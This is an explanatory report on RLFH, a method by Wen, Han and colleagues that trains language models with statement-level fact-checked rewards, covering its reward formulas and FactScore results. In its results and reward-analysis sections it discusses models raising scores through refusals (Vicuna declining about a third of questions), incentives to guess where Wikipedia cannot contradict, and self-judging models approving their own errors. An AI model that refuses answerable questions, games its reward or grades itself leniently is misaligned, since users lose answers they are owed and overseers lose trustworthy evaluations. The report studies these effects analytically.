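# Reinforcement Learning for Hallucination (RLFH): the work of Xueru Wen, Xianpei Han and co-authors on training language models with fact-checked rewards

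## What problem was RLFH built to solve, and who built it?

Reinforcement Learning for Hallucination (RLFH) is a training method meant to make a language model state fewer falsehoods. The model answers a question, a judge splits the answer into single factual claims and checks each one against Wikipedia, and the verdicts become rewards or penalties on the words that stated those claims. Wen, Lu and colleagues (2024) first described the method in *On-Policy Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) rebuilt it in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* so that the model being trained is also the judge. The two versions differ enough that it matters which one a result comes from.

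### What the authors mean by hallucination

A hallucination usually means a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, choosing each according to probabilities. This procedure does not distinguish recalled facts from plausible inventions.

Wen and colleagues define hallucination differently, as output that departs from what the model knows. Every model has a knowledge boundary, the line between what it has learned well enough to state correctly and what it has not. The model goes wrong if it gives a wrong answer to a question inside the boundary (a "misleading response"), answers a question outside it (a "reckless attempt"), or refuses to answer when it has the knowledge ("evasive ignorance").

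Alan Turing was born in 1912. A model that has learned this date but writes 1911 has given a misleading response, while a model that never learned it and writes 1911 has made a reckless attempt. Replying "I don't know" is evasive ignorance if the model has learned the date, but it is what the authors want if the model has not.

Read literally, this definition counts a lucky guess as a hallucination, because the model went beyond its knowledge and happened to be right. It also covers a refusal that contains no false statement. The aim is therefore broader than reducing errors, since the model should answer when it has the relevant knowledge and hold back when it doesn't.

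The authors acknowledge that nobody can see the boundary. An observer who sees a wrong answer or a refusal cannot tell which kind of failure produced it, and one response may mix several kinds. In an example from the 2024 version, the model was asked which television series has "Tina in the Sky with Diamonds" as the second episode of its fifth season. It first answered *Breaking Bad*, later in training *The Crown*, and finally declined, explaining that its training data ended in 2021. The authors count the refusal as proper caution about an unfamiliar question. Two different wrong guesses make that reading plausible, but the refusal would look the same if the model had the answer somewhere in its weights.

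So RLFH cannot directly reward a model for staying within its knowledge boundary. It rewards agreement with Wikipedia and relies on that incentive to keep the model within the boundary. If a true statement earned one point and a false one lost one point, answering would raise the model's score on average only where it was right more than half the time. A model trained this way should learn to tell its stronger subjects from its weaker ones, provided that it already has some internal signal of the difference.

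### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model, called the policy, writes its own answer rather than being given a correct one to copy. A procedure scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that tokens that led to high scores become more probable. The best-known use of this idea on language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the score usually comes from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. RLFH instead scores answers by checking their facts.

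The algorithm that makes the adjustments is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017. For each token, PPO estimates an advantage A: how much better the rewards from that point on turned out than the policy's usual performance would predict. It also computes a ratio ρ, the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer. PPO then maximizes the average of

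min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where "clip" holds ρ within a narrow band around 1. With ε at 0.2, a common choice, PPO gains nothing by making a good token more than 20% likelier than it was when the policy wrote it. The limit keeps one lucky or unlucky answer from throwing the model off course.

Many small updates can still add up to a large change in the model. Trainers therefore usually add a penalty that grows as the policy's token probabilities move away from those of the starting model, a distance usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Without this penalty, the policy may settle on strange text that the judge happens to score highly. The authors say little about it. The training objective in the 2024 version is simply the expected sum of the token rewards, and in the 2025 version the penalty appears only as a KL coefficient among the training settings.

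Training is on-policy when the scored answers come from the current policy, and off-policy when they come from another source, such as an earlier version of the same model or a different model.

### FactScore

Both versions of RLFH measure success mainly by FactScore. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, designed it for long answers, in which true and false claims sit side by side. An evaluator breaks an answer into atomic statements, short sentences that each carry one piece of information, and checks each against a chosen source. For an answer y,

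f(y) = (number of supported statements in y) ÷ (number of all statements in y)

and the model's FactScore is the average of f(y) over the questions that the model answers. Refusals drop out of the average. (*OpenFActScore* (2025), which presents an open-source form of the metric, describes it a little differently, as all supported facts divided by all generated facts. Under that formula long answers weigh more than short ones, whereas in the original every answer weighs the same.)

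Leaving out refusals has a large effect on FactScore. If a model answers two questions, with 9 of 10 statements supported in the first answer and 3 of 10 in the second, its FactScore is 0.6. If it declines the second question, its FactScore rises to 0.9, though it has learned nothing. When Min and colleagues asked the 2023 version of ChatGPT for biographies of 183 people, it declined 14.2% of the requests. Supported facts made up 50.0% of the total with refusals counted and 58.3%, the published FactScore, without them.

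In the same experiment, ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people it was asked about became rarer in the text that such models learn from, so a model that declined to discuss obscure people would look far more accurate. Declining may be what a user wants or it may be evasive, and FactScore cannot distinguish the two. Min and colleagues point out that the metric measures precision and not recall, so a model that abstains too often or writes fewer facts may score higher. A FactScore should therefore be reported with the response rate, which is the share of questions answered. Wen and colleagues report both.

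The definition also assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a statement, that all statements matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because together they meet these conditions reasonably well. RLFH departs from the second assumption in training, where the judge also rates each statement's informativeness from 1 to 5, according to how much it helps to answer the question. Wen and colleagues added this rating to stop the policy from earning its rewards through refusals and very short answers.

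### The case against earlier training methods

Researchers were already training models to be more truthful before RLFH. A common method was to probe what a model knows, build training examples to match, and fine-tune the model on them. Wen and colleagues find two main faults in this line of work.

One is its use of off-policy data. Suppose trainers collect several thousand answers from a model, mark the errors and train on the result. After enough updates, the model no longer gives those answers. If it used to say that Turing was born in 1911 and now says 1913, the training keeps correcting the old error and misses the new one. The authors add that the probing is unreliable, since its results can change with the wording of the prompt, and that examples built on it may miss the model's real knowledge boundary. They also see only limited value in checking a model's text against an outside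 source and editing it after it is written, because the model's tendency to make the errors remains.

On-policy training avoids stale data, but every new answer has to be checked while the training runs. People are too slow and too expensive for this. Min and colleagues paid about $4 to have people check a single biography, and at that rate one pass over the 20,000 training questions of the 2024 version would cost around $80,000. The method therefore nearly requires an automatic judge. It also needs considerable hardware. For the 2024 version, Wen and colleagues typically used eight A100 graphics processors to train the policy and four to eight more to run the judge, for half a day to a day per run.

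They also object to giving an answer a single overall score. Their example is a response about Turing that wrongly says he was born in 1911 and was American. If the same response also correctly said that he was a mathematician and worked on breaking German codes in the Second World War, a single score would make all four claims more likely in future or all four less likely, regardless of which were true. Scoring each statement separately can discourage the false birth year and nationality while reinforcing the correct profession and wartime work.

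Mixed answers of this kind are normal. In the biographies that Min and colleagues collected, ChatGPT's responses contained about 35 facts on average, and 40% of its sentences combined supported and unsupported facts. Scoring each sentence as a whole would therefore also have been too coarse.

This argument is weaker than it may seem, because the errors in individual whole-answer scores tend to cancel over many answers. Responses with the right birth year will score somewhat better on average than responses with the wrong one, and reinforcement learning can pick up that difference, given enough samples. The problem is better described as noise, which makes learning slower and less certain. The authors ran an experiment to test how much finer scoring helps in practice.

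### The authors and the two versions

Xueru Wen is the first author of both versions. The 2024 version, which went online on June 18, 2024, has eight authors, all at the Institute of Software of the Chinese Academy of Sciences or the academy's university in Beijing. They include Xianpei Han and Le Sun of the institute's Chinese Information Processing Laboratory. The 2025 version, first posted on February 17, 2025, added Jie Lou, Yuqiu Ji and Debing Zhang of Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social media company behind the app known abroad as RedNote. dblp, a computer science bibliography, also lists these three with Wen, Han and others on Cheems, a project on reward models for Chinese. The final text of the 2025 version came out in July 2025 in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a companion volume to the association's annual conference.

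Han has worked at the Institute of Software since 2010 and has been a researcher, a rank equivalent to full professor, since 2018, according to X-MOL's *韩先培*, his entry in a Chinese directory of academic supervisors. His field is natural language processing. His early papers dealt with entity linking, which matches a name in a text to the person or thing it refers to in a knowledge base, a task similar to the fact-checking in RLFH. He is one of eleven authors of the 2025 version of the paper, and Yaojie Lu and Ben He are its corresponding authors, so its claims are the group's rather than Han's in particular.

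The authors changed nearly every component between the two versions. In 2024 they trained Vicuna, an open model derived from Meta's Llama 2. In 2025 they moved to newer open models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. The change of judge matters more. In 2024 a separate, larger model, Mixtral, did the checking, although the authors also tried several other judges, including the Vicuna model they were training. Self-judging became the method itself in 2025, when "self-alignment" entered the title. However, the model being trained still checks its statements against Wikipedia rather than its own memory. Because the trained models, the judge and the evaluator all changed together, a difference in scores between the versions cannot be attributed to any one of them.

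| | 2024 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Title | *On-Policy Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* | *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* |
| Trained models | Vicuna-7B | Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B |
| Judge during training | Mixtral-8x7B | The policy itself |
| Training questions | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Evaluator for FactScore | GPT-4 | Qwen2.5-72B |

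## How does RLFH turn a fact check into rewards on single tokens?

In the 2025 version of RLFH, the policy rates the statements in its own answers. Two formulas turn the ratings into numerical rewards, and a matching procedure assigns these to particular tokens. PPO then updates the policy, which answers the next batch of questions and rates the statements in those answers.

### From an answer to a list of verdicts

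The training questions come from HotpotQA, a collection in which most questions require facts from two Wikipedia articles. Wen and colleagues leave out questions that lack a matching Wikipedia page. The example script in the released code, AlignRM's *RLFH*, has the policy write one answer per question.

The prompts printed in the paper contain an example that runs through every step. The question is which magazine started first, *Arthur's Magazine* or *First for Women*. The sample answer begins by calling this difficult to say, then makes the following claims:

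- *Arthur's Magazine* is likely the older of the two.
- It was possibly founded in 1923 by Arthur K. Watson, a leading publisher of magazines for men.
- *First for Women* was not founded until 1989.
- It was a spin-off of *Family Circle*, which dates from 1957.

The answer to the question is right, but much of the detail is not. *Arthur's Magazine* ran from 1844 to 1846.

The policy, now acting as judge, divides the answer into sentences and then extracts the atomic statements from each. The sentence about Watson yields three: the magazine's founding year, its founder, and Watson's profession. The judge skips the opening remark about difficulty because it contains no checkable fact. According to Wen and colleagues, working sentence by sentence produces finer-grained statements and makes it easier to trace each one back to its place in the answer.

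For each statement, the system retrieves passages from a 2023 copy of English Wikipedia. The judge reads them and decides whether they support the statement. A 7-billion-parameter model that does not remember when a magazine was founded may still recognize the date in a paragraph, which is what makes self-judging plausible. The paper describes five possible verdicts:

- **Correct:** the passages support the statement.
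- **Hedged correct:** the statement is true but worded with uncertainty.
- **Vague:** the passages do not settle the matter.
- **Hedged wrong:** the statement is false but worded with uncertainty.
- **Wrong:** the passages contradict the statement.

The judge then rates how informative each statement is, this time with the question and the whole answer in view. A 5 means that the statement answers the question, a 4 that it provides crucial information, a 3 that it is relevant, a 2 that it is supplementary, and a 1 that it is useless. Truth does not affect this rating, and one of the 2024 prompts includes an explicit instruction to disregard it, so the false founding date of 1923 still gets a 4.

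The sample answer has seven statements, so judging it takes 15 model calls, with one for extraction, seven for verification and seven for informativeness. If every training answer also had seven statements, one pass through the 10,000 questions would take about 150,000 judging calls.

### The two reward formulas

Each statement earns a truthfulness reward:

r_truth = α · f(k_truth) · |g(k_info)|

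Here k_truth is the verdict and k_info the informativeness rating. The functions f and g are lookup tables that the authors set by hand, and α is a weight. For Qwen, f is 0.45 for a correct statement, 0.35 for a hedged correct one, −1 for a vague one, −1.5 for a hedged wrong one and −1.7 for a wrong one. For ratings from 5 down to 1, g is 1.25, 1, 0.75, 0.1 and −0.2. The weight α is 1.

Multiplying by g penalizes a mistake about something important more than a mistake about a side issue. Wen and colleagues justify this by arguing that one critical error tends to lead a model into more. The formula uses the absolute value of g because g is negative for useless statements. Without it, a false and useless statement would earn a positive reward, −1.7 × −0.2 = +0.34.

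Each sentence also earns an informativeness reward, based on all the statements in it:

r_info = β · log( μ + max( ε, Σ g(k_info) ) )

For Qwen, β is 1.2 and μ is 1. A sentence with one statement rated 4 therefore earns 1.2 × log 2, or about 0.83 if the logarithm is natural. The constant ε sets a minimum for the sum. Without it, five useless statements in a sentence would bring the sum to −1, and the formula would require the logarithm of zero, which is undefined.

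The second formula is meant to keep the policy from learning not to answer. Under the Qwen values, the penalty for a false statement is nearly four times the reward for a true one. With the truthfulness reward alone, a statement would need at least a 79% chance of being true (1.7 ÷ 2.15) for its expected reward to be positive. The untrained Qwen model's FactScore on HotpotQA was 0.634, so declining to answer would usually have given a higher reward.

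Because of the logarithm, each further statement in a sentence adds less to the informativeness reward. A second statement rated 4 adds 0.49 and a third adds 0.35. But the count restarts with every sentence, so two such statements earn 1.32 in one sentence and 1.66 in separate sentences. The formula is meant to limit padding, but it also favors short sentences with one fact each.

### Placing the rewards and updating the policy

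The judge's statements are rewordings, so the system has to find where the answer made each claim. It first matches the statement to its sentence by their longest common subsequence, the longest series of characters that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. "Arthur's Magazine was founded by Arthur K. Watson" can therefore match a sentence that has the same words with "possibly" and "in 1923" between them. The system then finds the sentence in the full answer by longest common substring, which allows no gaps. The truthfulness reward goes on the token where the statement ends, here a token in "Watson". Wen and co-authors say they trace the informativeness reward back in the same way, and their diagram shows one for each sentence.

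Most tokens therefore receive no direct reward. PPO still adjusts their probabilities, because a token's advantage depends on all the rewards from that point on. A penalty at "Watson" counts against the words leading up to the name, and also against the harmless sentence before it, but not against later sentences. A second network, the critic, reduces this spillover by predicting the rewards still to come, so that PPO reacts mainly to results that were better or worse than expected.

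The policy also has to stay reasonably close to the starting model. Trainers measure the gap with the KL divergence, which they estimate from sampled tokens. Let r be a token's probability under the starting model divided by its probability under the policy. A simple estimator, k1 = −log r, can be negative for single tokens. A common alternative, k3 = r − 1 − log r, is never negative but can become enormous when r is large. At least one 2025 version of the paper proposes a hybrid, k4, meant to avoid both problems. It equals k3 when k1 is negative and the smaller of k1 and k3 otherwise. This definition contains a small mathematical slip. When k1 is not negative, k3 is never larger than k1, so k4 always equals k3 and can still become enormous when r is large.

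As printed, k4 is always the same as k3. If k1 is zero or more, then r is at most 1, and since k3 = r − 1 + k1, the smaller of k1 and k3 is always k3. k4 also doesn't help with very large values, because they arise when k1 is negative, where k4 is defined as k3. k4 is therefore not a new estimator, but this does not undermine RLFH, since k3 is a standard choice. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (2025) disputes the claim that k3 is superior, and argues that trainers should judge such estimators by the updates they produce, not by how well they measure the divergence.

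Training the 2025 version takes much less computing than training the 2024 version. Wen and colleagues report that a run took under an hour and a half on two machines with eight graphics processors each, or at most 24 processor-hours. A typical run of the 2024 version took roughly 144 to 384 processor-hours. Dropping the separate judge probably explains part of the reduction, since AlignRM's example script puts all the models on the same 16 processors. The 2025 version also used half as many questions and different training software.

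### The sample answer, scored

Wen and colleagues do not publish a total reward for the answer about the two magazines, but one of their 2024 prompts includes a verdict and a rating for each of the seven statements, which is enough to calculate one. The figures below are this report's own calculation. They apply the 2025 formulas to those labels with the Qwen values, using natural logarithms and leaving out the KL penalty. The informativeness reward appears beside the last statement of each sentence.

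| Statement | Verdict | Rating | Truthfulness reward | Informativeness reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Arthur's Magazine* likely started first | Correct | 5 | +0.56 | +0.97 |
| It was possibly founded in 1923 | Wrong | 4 | −1.70 | |
| It was founded by Arthur K. Watson | Wrong | 3 | −1.28 | |
| Watson is a prominent publisher of men's magazines | Vague | 2 | −0.10 | +1.26 |
| *First for Women* was not founded until 1989 | Correct | 4 | +0.45 | +0.83 |
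| It was a spin-off of *Family Circle* | Vague | 3 | −0.75 | |
| *Family Circle* was founded in 1957 | Vague | 2 | −0.10 | +0.74 |

The truthfulness rewards add up to −2.91 and the informativeness rewards to +3.80, for a total of about +0.89. A refusal contains no statements and gets 0, so an answer with two supported statements out of seven scores higher than a refusal. The sentence about Watson gets the largest informativeness reward of the four, although it contains both falsehoods.

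With the values used for Llama, the same answer totals −2.82, and a refusal would score higher. The two models therefore trained under quite different incentives, even though the formulas were the same.

The errors are still penalized even though the total is positive. The Watson sentence has a net reward of −1.82, and the one about *Family Circle* has −0.11. An answer without either sentence would earn about 2.8 instead of 0.89, so training still favors dropping them. The total matters for the choice between this answer and no answer.

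The rewards that Wen and colleagues published in 2024, under an earlier set of values, follow a similar pattern. In the television example, the *Breaking Bad* answer earned −5.7, the *Crown* answer −2.1 and the refusal 0. Another question asked whether two plant genera, Veratrum and Leontopodium, belong to the same family. They don't, but an answer saying they do still earned 0.46. A correct "no" with a mistake about one of the families earned 3.4, and a much longer, mostly correct answer earned 16.7. The rewards are added up with no adjustment for length, so a policy that is usually right about a subject can earn much more by saying more about it.

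### How sure the policy has to be

The same arithmetic gives a break-even point, the probability of being true at which a statement's expected reward is zero, the same as for saying nothing. Under the Qwen values, a sentence with a single statement rated 4 earns 0.45 + 0.83 = 1.28 if the statement is true and −1.70 + 0.83 = −0.87 if it is false. If the statement has a probability p of being true, the expected reward is 1.28p − 0.87(1 − p), which is positive when p is above about 40%. Under the Llama values, the break-even point is about 57%.

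With the Qwen values, then, stating an important fact can raise the policy's expected reward even when the fact is more likely false than true. This is odd for a method meant to reduce hallucination. It happens because the method rewards informativeness regardless of truth, and a designer who wanted a more cautious model could lower β or raise the penalties.

The next table gives the Qwen figures for other ratings, again assuming that the sentence contains only one statement and that the judge makes no mistakes.

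| Rating | Reward if correct | Reward if vague | Reward if wrong | Break-even chance of being true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (answers the question) | +1.54 | −0.28 | −1.15 | 43% |
| 4 (crucial) | +1.28 | −0.17 | −0.87 | 40% |
| 3 (relevant) | +1.01 | −0.08 | −0.60 | 37% |
| 2 (supplementary) | +0.16 | +0.01 | −0.06 | 26% |

A true but supplementary fact earns a reward of about 0.16 under the Qwen values and 0.68 under the Llama values. Both are positive, so the policy gains by adding side facts that it is sure of. For Qwen the gain is small, since ten such sentences earn about as much as one that correctly answers the question. The authors seem to have reduced this incentive deliberately. Their 2024 example values set g to 1 for a supplementary fact and 1.2 for a crucial one, but they later used 0.1 and 1 for Qwen.

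Adding a fact to an existing sentence requires more confidence than putting it in a new one, because the informativeness reward grows more slowly within a sentence. With the Qwen values, a second statement rated 4 raises the expected reward only if its chance of being correct is above about 56%, compared with 40% if it has its own sentence.

The "vague" column gives the rewards when Wikipedia lacks the relevant information or the search misses the right page. A true statement rated 4 then receives −0.17 instead of +1.28, and nothing in the reward shows that retrieval was at fault. If the search failed to find support for one in five true statements, the break-even point would rise from 40% to about 47%. The policy may therefore learn to avoid subjects that Wikipedia covers thinly, even where its knowledge is sound. This could be mistaken for caution at the limits of its knowledge.

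The same rule penalizes made-up details less when nobody can check them. The penalty is 0.17 if the retrieved pages don't mention the matter and 0.87 if they contradict it. Saying nothing is better than either, but a policy that is going to guess anyway does better to guess where the encyclopedia has nothing to contradict it. The break-even points show only which habits the rewards encourage, and it would take experiments to find out whether a policy actually learns them.

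### Where the text, the prompts and the code disagree

The paper describes five verdicts, but the verification prompt printed in the 2025 version lists only correct, vague and wrong. AlignRM's example script assigns values to all five, so the other two, hedged verdicts were at least part of the design. If training used the printed prompt, the judge would have had no reason to give them.

The number of labels affects what the policy learns about expressing doubt. With all five labels, hedging slightly lowers the reward for a true statement and reduces the penalty for a false one. For a single statement rated 4, the Qwen values would give the highest expected reward for silence if the statement's probability of being true is below about 36%, for a hedged claim between 36% and 67%, and for a plain claim above that. With three labels, "possibly founded in 1923" and "founded in 1923" earn the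 same reward, so the policy has no incentive to say when it is unsure.

The example in the 2024 prompt, which the table above is based on, suggests that the judge may overlook hedges even when it has all five labels. The example marks "likely started first" as plainly correct and "possibly founded in 1923" as plainly wrong. It also marks the claim about Watson as wrong, although the supplied passages state only that T.S. Arthur edited the magazine and don't mention a founder. By the prompt's definitions, "vague" would have been the better label. Under the Qwen values, that one change would shift the answer's total by about half a point, which is more than half of the total.

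Wen and colleagues don't say whether the program removes punctuation before matching characters, though it may well do so. If it doesn't, the full stop that ends each statement will normally match the full stop that ends the sentence. Every truthfulness reward would then fall on the sentence's last token, and much of the advantage of scoring statements separately would be lost. Wen and colleagues also don't name the retrieval method or say how many passages the judge receives, so it is hard to estimate how often a true statement is judged vague.

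A more important uncertainty is whether the judge was given the dataset's answers throughout training. Wen and colleagues say that RLFH collects its rewards "without human intervention", but the materials in the verification example include a line stating that the correct answer may be *Arthur's Magazine*, along with two encyclopedia passages. HotpotQA supplies such answers, which were written by people. The printed template has only a blank space for the materials, so it doesn't show whether the judge was always given the answer. If it was, RLFH needs no new human labels but still depends on old ones for the most valuable statement in each response, the one that answers the question. Someone applying the method to questions without known answers would have to rely on retrieval alone, and could expect a less reliable judge.

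## How much did RLFH improve factual accuracy, and at what cost?

In the 2025 experiments, RLFH raised the average FactScore from 0.638 to 0.668 for Qwen and from 0.639 to 0.686 for Llama. Qwen achieved much of its gain by answering fewer questions and giving less information. Llama cut back less, and on one of the three test sets its answers contained more true claims and fewer false ones than before training.

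### The 2025 results

Wen and colleagues trained both models on HotpotQA alone and tested them on three sets of prompts:

- 256 further HotpotQA questions
- 191 questions from SQuADv2, another collection built on Wikipedia articles
- the biography requests from the original FactScore study, about 182 of them judging by the published response rates

The second and third sets test whether the effect carries over to unfamiliar questions and to a different kind of writing. Each cell below gives the figures before and after training.

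| Model and test | FactScore | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, HotpotQA | 0.634 → 0.651 | 9.13 → 7.30 | 4.80 → 3.66 | 0.926 → 0.902 |
| Qwen, SQuADv2 | 0.813 → 0.830 | 21.09 → 17.29 | 4.82 → 3.55 | 0.974 → 0.963 |
| Qwen, biographies | 0.467 → 0.523 | 20.91 → 17.54 | 23.13 → 15.52 | 0.731 → 0.593 |
| Llama, HotpotQA | 0.653 → 0.714 | 4.57 → 6.23 | 2.44 → 2.10 | 0.988 → 1.000 |
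| Llama, SQuADv2 | 0.777 → 0.786 | 22.75 → 21.23 | 6.02 → 5.32 | 0.984 → 0.995 |
| Llama, biographies | 0.487 → 0.558 | 17.65 → 17.30 | 12.54 → 10.98 | 0.841 → 0.791 |

The score rose in all six rows. Both models gained most on biographies, although neither had trained on them.

Wen and colleagues also compared RLFH with four existing methods. DOLA chooses each token by contrasting the predictions of later and earlier layers. ITI (inference-time intervention) shifts the model's activations in a direction associated with true answers. The other two methods retrain the model. FACT-SFT trains it on answers selected for accuracy, and FACT-DPO trains it on pairs of answers to prefer the more accurate one. The best of the four averaged 0.653. FACT-SFT scored close to RLFH on biographies but produced only about a third as many correct facts.

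### Accuracy or caution?

FactScore leaves out refusals, so some of these gains may come from models declining prompts they would have answered poorly. The response rates imply that Qwen wrote about 133 biographies before training and 108 afterwards. If the 25 it newly declined would have scored 0.23 on average, dropping them would account for the whole rise from 0.467 to 0.523, with no improvement in the other 108. A score of 0.23 is plausible for obscure people, since ChatGPT scored 0.16 on the rarest names in the original FactScore study. Qwen's gain on HotpotQA may have the same explanation. It declined about six more questions after training, and if its earlier answers to them contained nothing true, removing those answers would explain nearly all of the gain.

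Qwen may still have learned something useful. Declining to write about the right 25 people requires some ability to recognize which ones it has little information about, and that is part of what the authors wanted. But the published averages can't separate this ability from writing more accurate biographies.

If the fact counts cover only answered requests, RLFH cut the number of true facts Qwen gave per biography requested by about a third, from about 15.3 to 10.4, and the number of false ones by nearly half, from 16.9 to 9.2.

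Refusals can't explain Llama's results so easily. It declined about nine more biographies after training than before. Even if all nine had scored zero, removing them would have raised the average only to about 0.517, but the trained model reached 0.558. On HotpotQA it answered every question, with 36% more correct facts per answer and 14% fewer incorrect ones. This is the paper's best evidence that RLFH can do more than make a model cautious.

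Llama's improvement on biographies depends on how the results are averaged. FactScore, which counts every answer equally, shows a gain of seven points. If all the facts are pooled instead, the counts in the table imply that 58.5% were correct before training and 61.2% after, a gain of under three points. On HotpotQA, pooling raises Llama's gain from six points to almost ten.

Qwen became more reticent than Llama, even though its reward settings were more lenient. Llama rarely declined to answer outside the biographies. The starting models may matter more than the rewards here. Before training, Qwen already declined over a quarter of the biographies. Untrained Llama gave short HotpotQA answers, with about seven facts to Qwen's fourteen, so it had room to add facts it was sure of.

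None of the four measures shows whether the model answered the question. For example, an answer that named the wrong magazine as the older one but added six true background facts would score 0.86. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) makes a similar criticism of FactScore and related metrics, which score what a model says and not what a rich answer should contain. Wen and colleagues partly address this problem by reporting that, on 5,000 HotpotQA questions held out from training, the statements in Qwen's answers became more informative on average, so the model didn't simply learn to state safe trivia. They also report a small increase in answers with very low informativeness, which they attribute to cautious replies and refusals.

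### The 2024 results

The 2024 version reported a gain that looks much larger, "+17.9% FactScore on average", and an advantage of 2.0% over earlier training methods. The 17.9% is an average of the relative increases on the three test sets, and the biographies contribute most to it. By the same calculation, the 2025 gains are about 5.6% for Qwen and 8.4% for Llama.

The drawback was also clearer in 2024. Vicuna's response rate on HotpotQA fell from 0.91 to 0.645, so it declined about 68 more of the 256 questions. A model that declines a third of ordinary trivia questions would annoy most users, even if the answers it does give are accurate.

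Wen and colleagues measured this trade-off by training Vicuna with several settings of the reward tables and stopping at different points. Using GPT-4 as the evaluator, they plotted the accuracy of the model's statements against the average number of statements per answer. Every improvement in accuracy came with fewer statements. They attribute this mainly to refusals and conclude that developers should balance accuracy and the number of statements to suit the use, and not expect "an omniscient model".

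The trade-off between accuracy and number of statements held for Qwen on all three test sets and for Llama on two. The exception was Llama's 2025 result on HotpotQA, where both accuracy and the number of statements went up.

### Does finer scoring help?

To test their objection to whole-answer scores, Wen and colleagues trained each model three times. They combined all the feedback into a single reward for the response in one run, gave rewards at the end of each sentence in another, and used the standard statement-level rewards in the third.

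| Reward given to | Qwen, average FactScore | Llama, average FactScore |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.638 | 0.639 |
| Whole answer | 0.651 | 0.647 |
| Sentence | 0.655 | 0.669 |
| Statement | 0.668 | 0.686 |

The order is the same for both models, and the effect is fairly large relative to the total gain. Whole-answer scoring produced less than half of Qwen's improvement and about a sixth of Llama's. It left both models no better than the best baseline, at 0.653, so RLFH's lead over older methods seems to depend on the finer rewards. On SQuADv2, whole-answer scoring lowered Llama's score from 0.777 to 0.758.

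The evidence that statement-level feedback improves accuracy more than sentence-level feedback is weaker. On SQuADv2, the sentence-level Llama scored slightly higher, at 0.789 against 0.786. On biographies, the statement-level model led by 0.558 to 0.520, but it answered only 79% of the requests, while the sentence-level model answered 92%, or about 24 more people. If the sentence-level model averaged 0.29 on those 24, the two were equally accurate on everyone else.

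The same pattern is stronger in Qwen. Its response rate on biographies fell from 0.731 without training to 0.654, 0.637 and 0.593 as the rewards became finer. Finer rewards may have made it more accurate, or they may only have made it cautious faster. The experiment supports the paper's claim that scoring whole answers is inefficient, but it provides much less evidence about whether splitting sentences into single facts is worthwhile.

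### Can a model judge itself?

With self-judging, the judge changes during training. Wen and colleagues compared this with three judge models whose weights stayed fixed: DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

| Trained model | Judge | Average FactScore | FactScore, biographies | Correct facts, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | DeepSeek, frozen | 0.643 | 0.493 | 20.68 |
| Qwen | Llama, frozen | 0.666 | 0.530 | 20.75 |
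| Qwen | Qwen, frozen | 0.668 | 0.523 | 19.09 |
| Qwen | Itself | 0.668 | 0.523 | 17.54 |
| Llama | DeepSeek, frozen | 0.663 | 0.520 | 5.70 |
| Llama | Qwen, frozen | 0.679 | 0.571 | 6.78 |
| Llama | Llama, frozen | 0.675 | 0.575 | 15.06 |
| Llama | Itself | 0.686 | 0.558 | 17.30 |

For Qwen, self-judging tied with using a frozen copy of the same model as the judge, and the frozen copy preserved more correct facts on every test set. For Llama, self-judging had the highest average but scored lower than both the frozen Llama and the frozen Qwen on biographies. Wen and co-authors write that self-judging "notably outperforms" every fixed judge for Llama, but its margin over the best of them is 0.007, which is too small to justify that description.

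The choice of judge had a much larger effect on how much information Llama's answers contained. With a frozen Qwen as judge, Llama's biographies went from nearly eighteen correct facts before training to about seven. When Llama judged itself, they still had seventeen. The strongest argument for self-judging is therefore practical. It did about as well as the alternatives, kept Llama's answers detailed, and needed no second model.

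In the 2024 judge test, the weakest judge, Vicuna-7B, produced the highest HotpotQA score, with few facts per answer, and GPT-4 produced the lowest. This doesn't show that weak judges are better, because the prompts differed along with the judges and the score favors short answers. GPT-4 was slow and expensive to call, so the researchers had it extract, verify and rate all the statements in one step, which yields fewer and coarser statements than the separate prompts they used with the open models.

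Wen, Han and their co-authors warn that models that judge their own answers might produce false ones "while simultaneously validating their own errors", in a cycle that people would find hard or impossible to check. For example, a model that has wrongly learned that Turing was born in 1911 will write that year and may well mark it correct when checking its own answer.

Checking facts against documents addresses much of this worry. Min and colleagues had ChatGPT estimate the FactScore of its own biographies, which human annotators had put at 58.3%. ChatGPT estimated 90.1% from memory and 65.1% when given Wikipedia passages to read. The passages also raised its F1 score for identifying unsupported facts (a score out of 100 that balances missed errors against false alarms) from 25.4 to 80.2. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) likewise argues that a language model's judgment alone is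 not a reliable measure of accuracy in long answers.

The remaining errors are still biased in the model's favor. Even when ChatGPT was given the passages, most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported facts. In one of Min and colleagues' examples, a model judged the claim that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian to be supported, although Wikipedia describes him as Canadian. Min and colleagues blame an association between the name and the nationality. Wen and colleagues worry about this kind of error because the association that leads a model to write a false claim can also lead it to approve that claim, even when it has the Wikipedia text.

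Small judges may benefit less from the documents. For a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, the passages raised the same F1 score on ChatGPT's biographies only from 52.2 to 61.9. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 are considerably better at reading comprehension, so they can probably do better than this.

The way RLFH assigns rewards also gives some protection against the policy becoming a lenient judge of its own answers. Rewards go to the tokens of the answer, not to the verdicts, so training doesn't directly reward leniency. The policy could still become more lenient, since the same weights produce both the answers and the verdicts. Qwen2.5-72B, a separate and much larger model, scored the final answers as more accurate, which rules out the worst case, in which rewards rise while the answers get no better. It doesn't rule out particular false beliefs that survive training because the policy keeps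 judging them to be true.

### How firm are the numbers?

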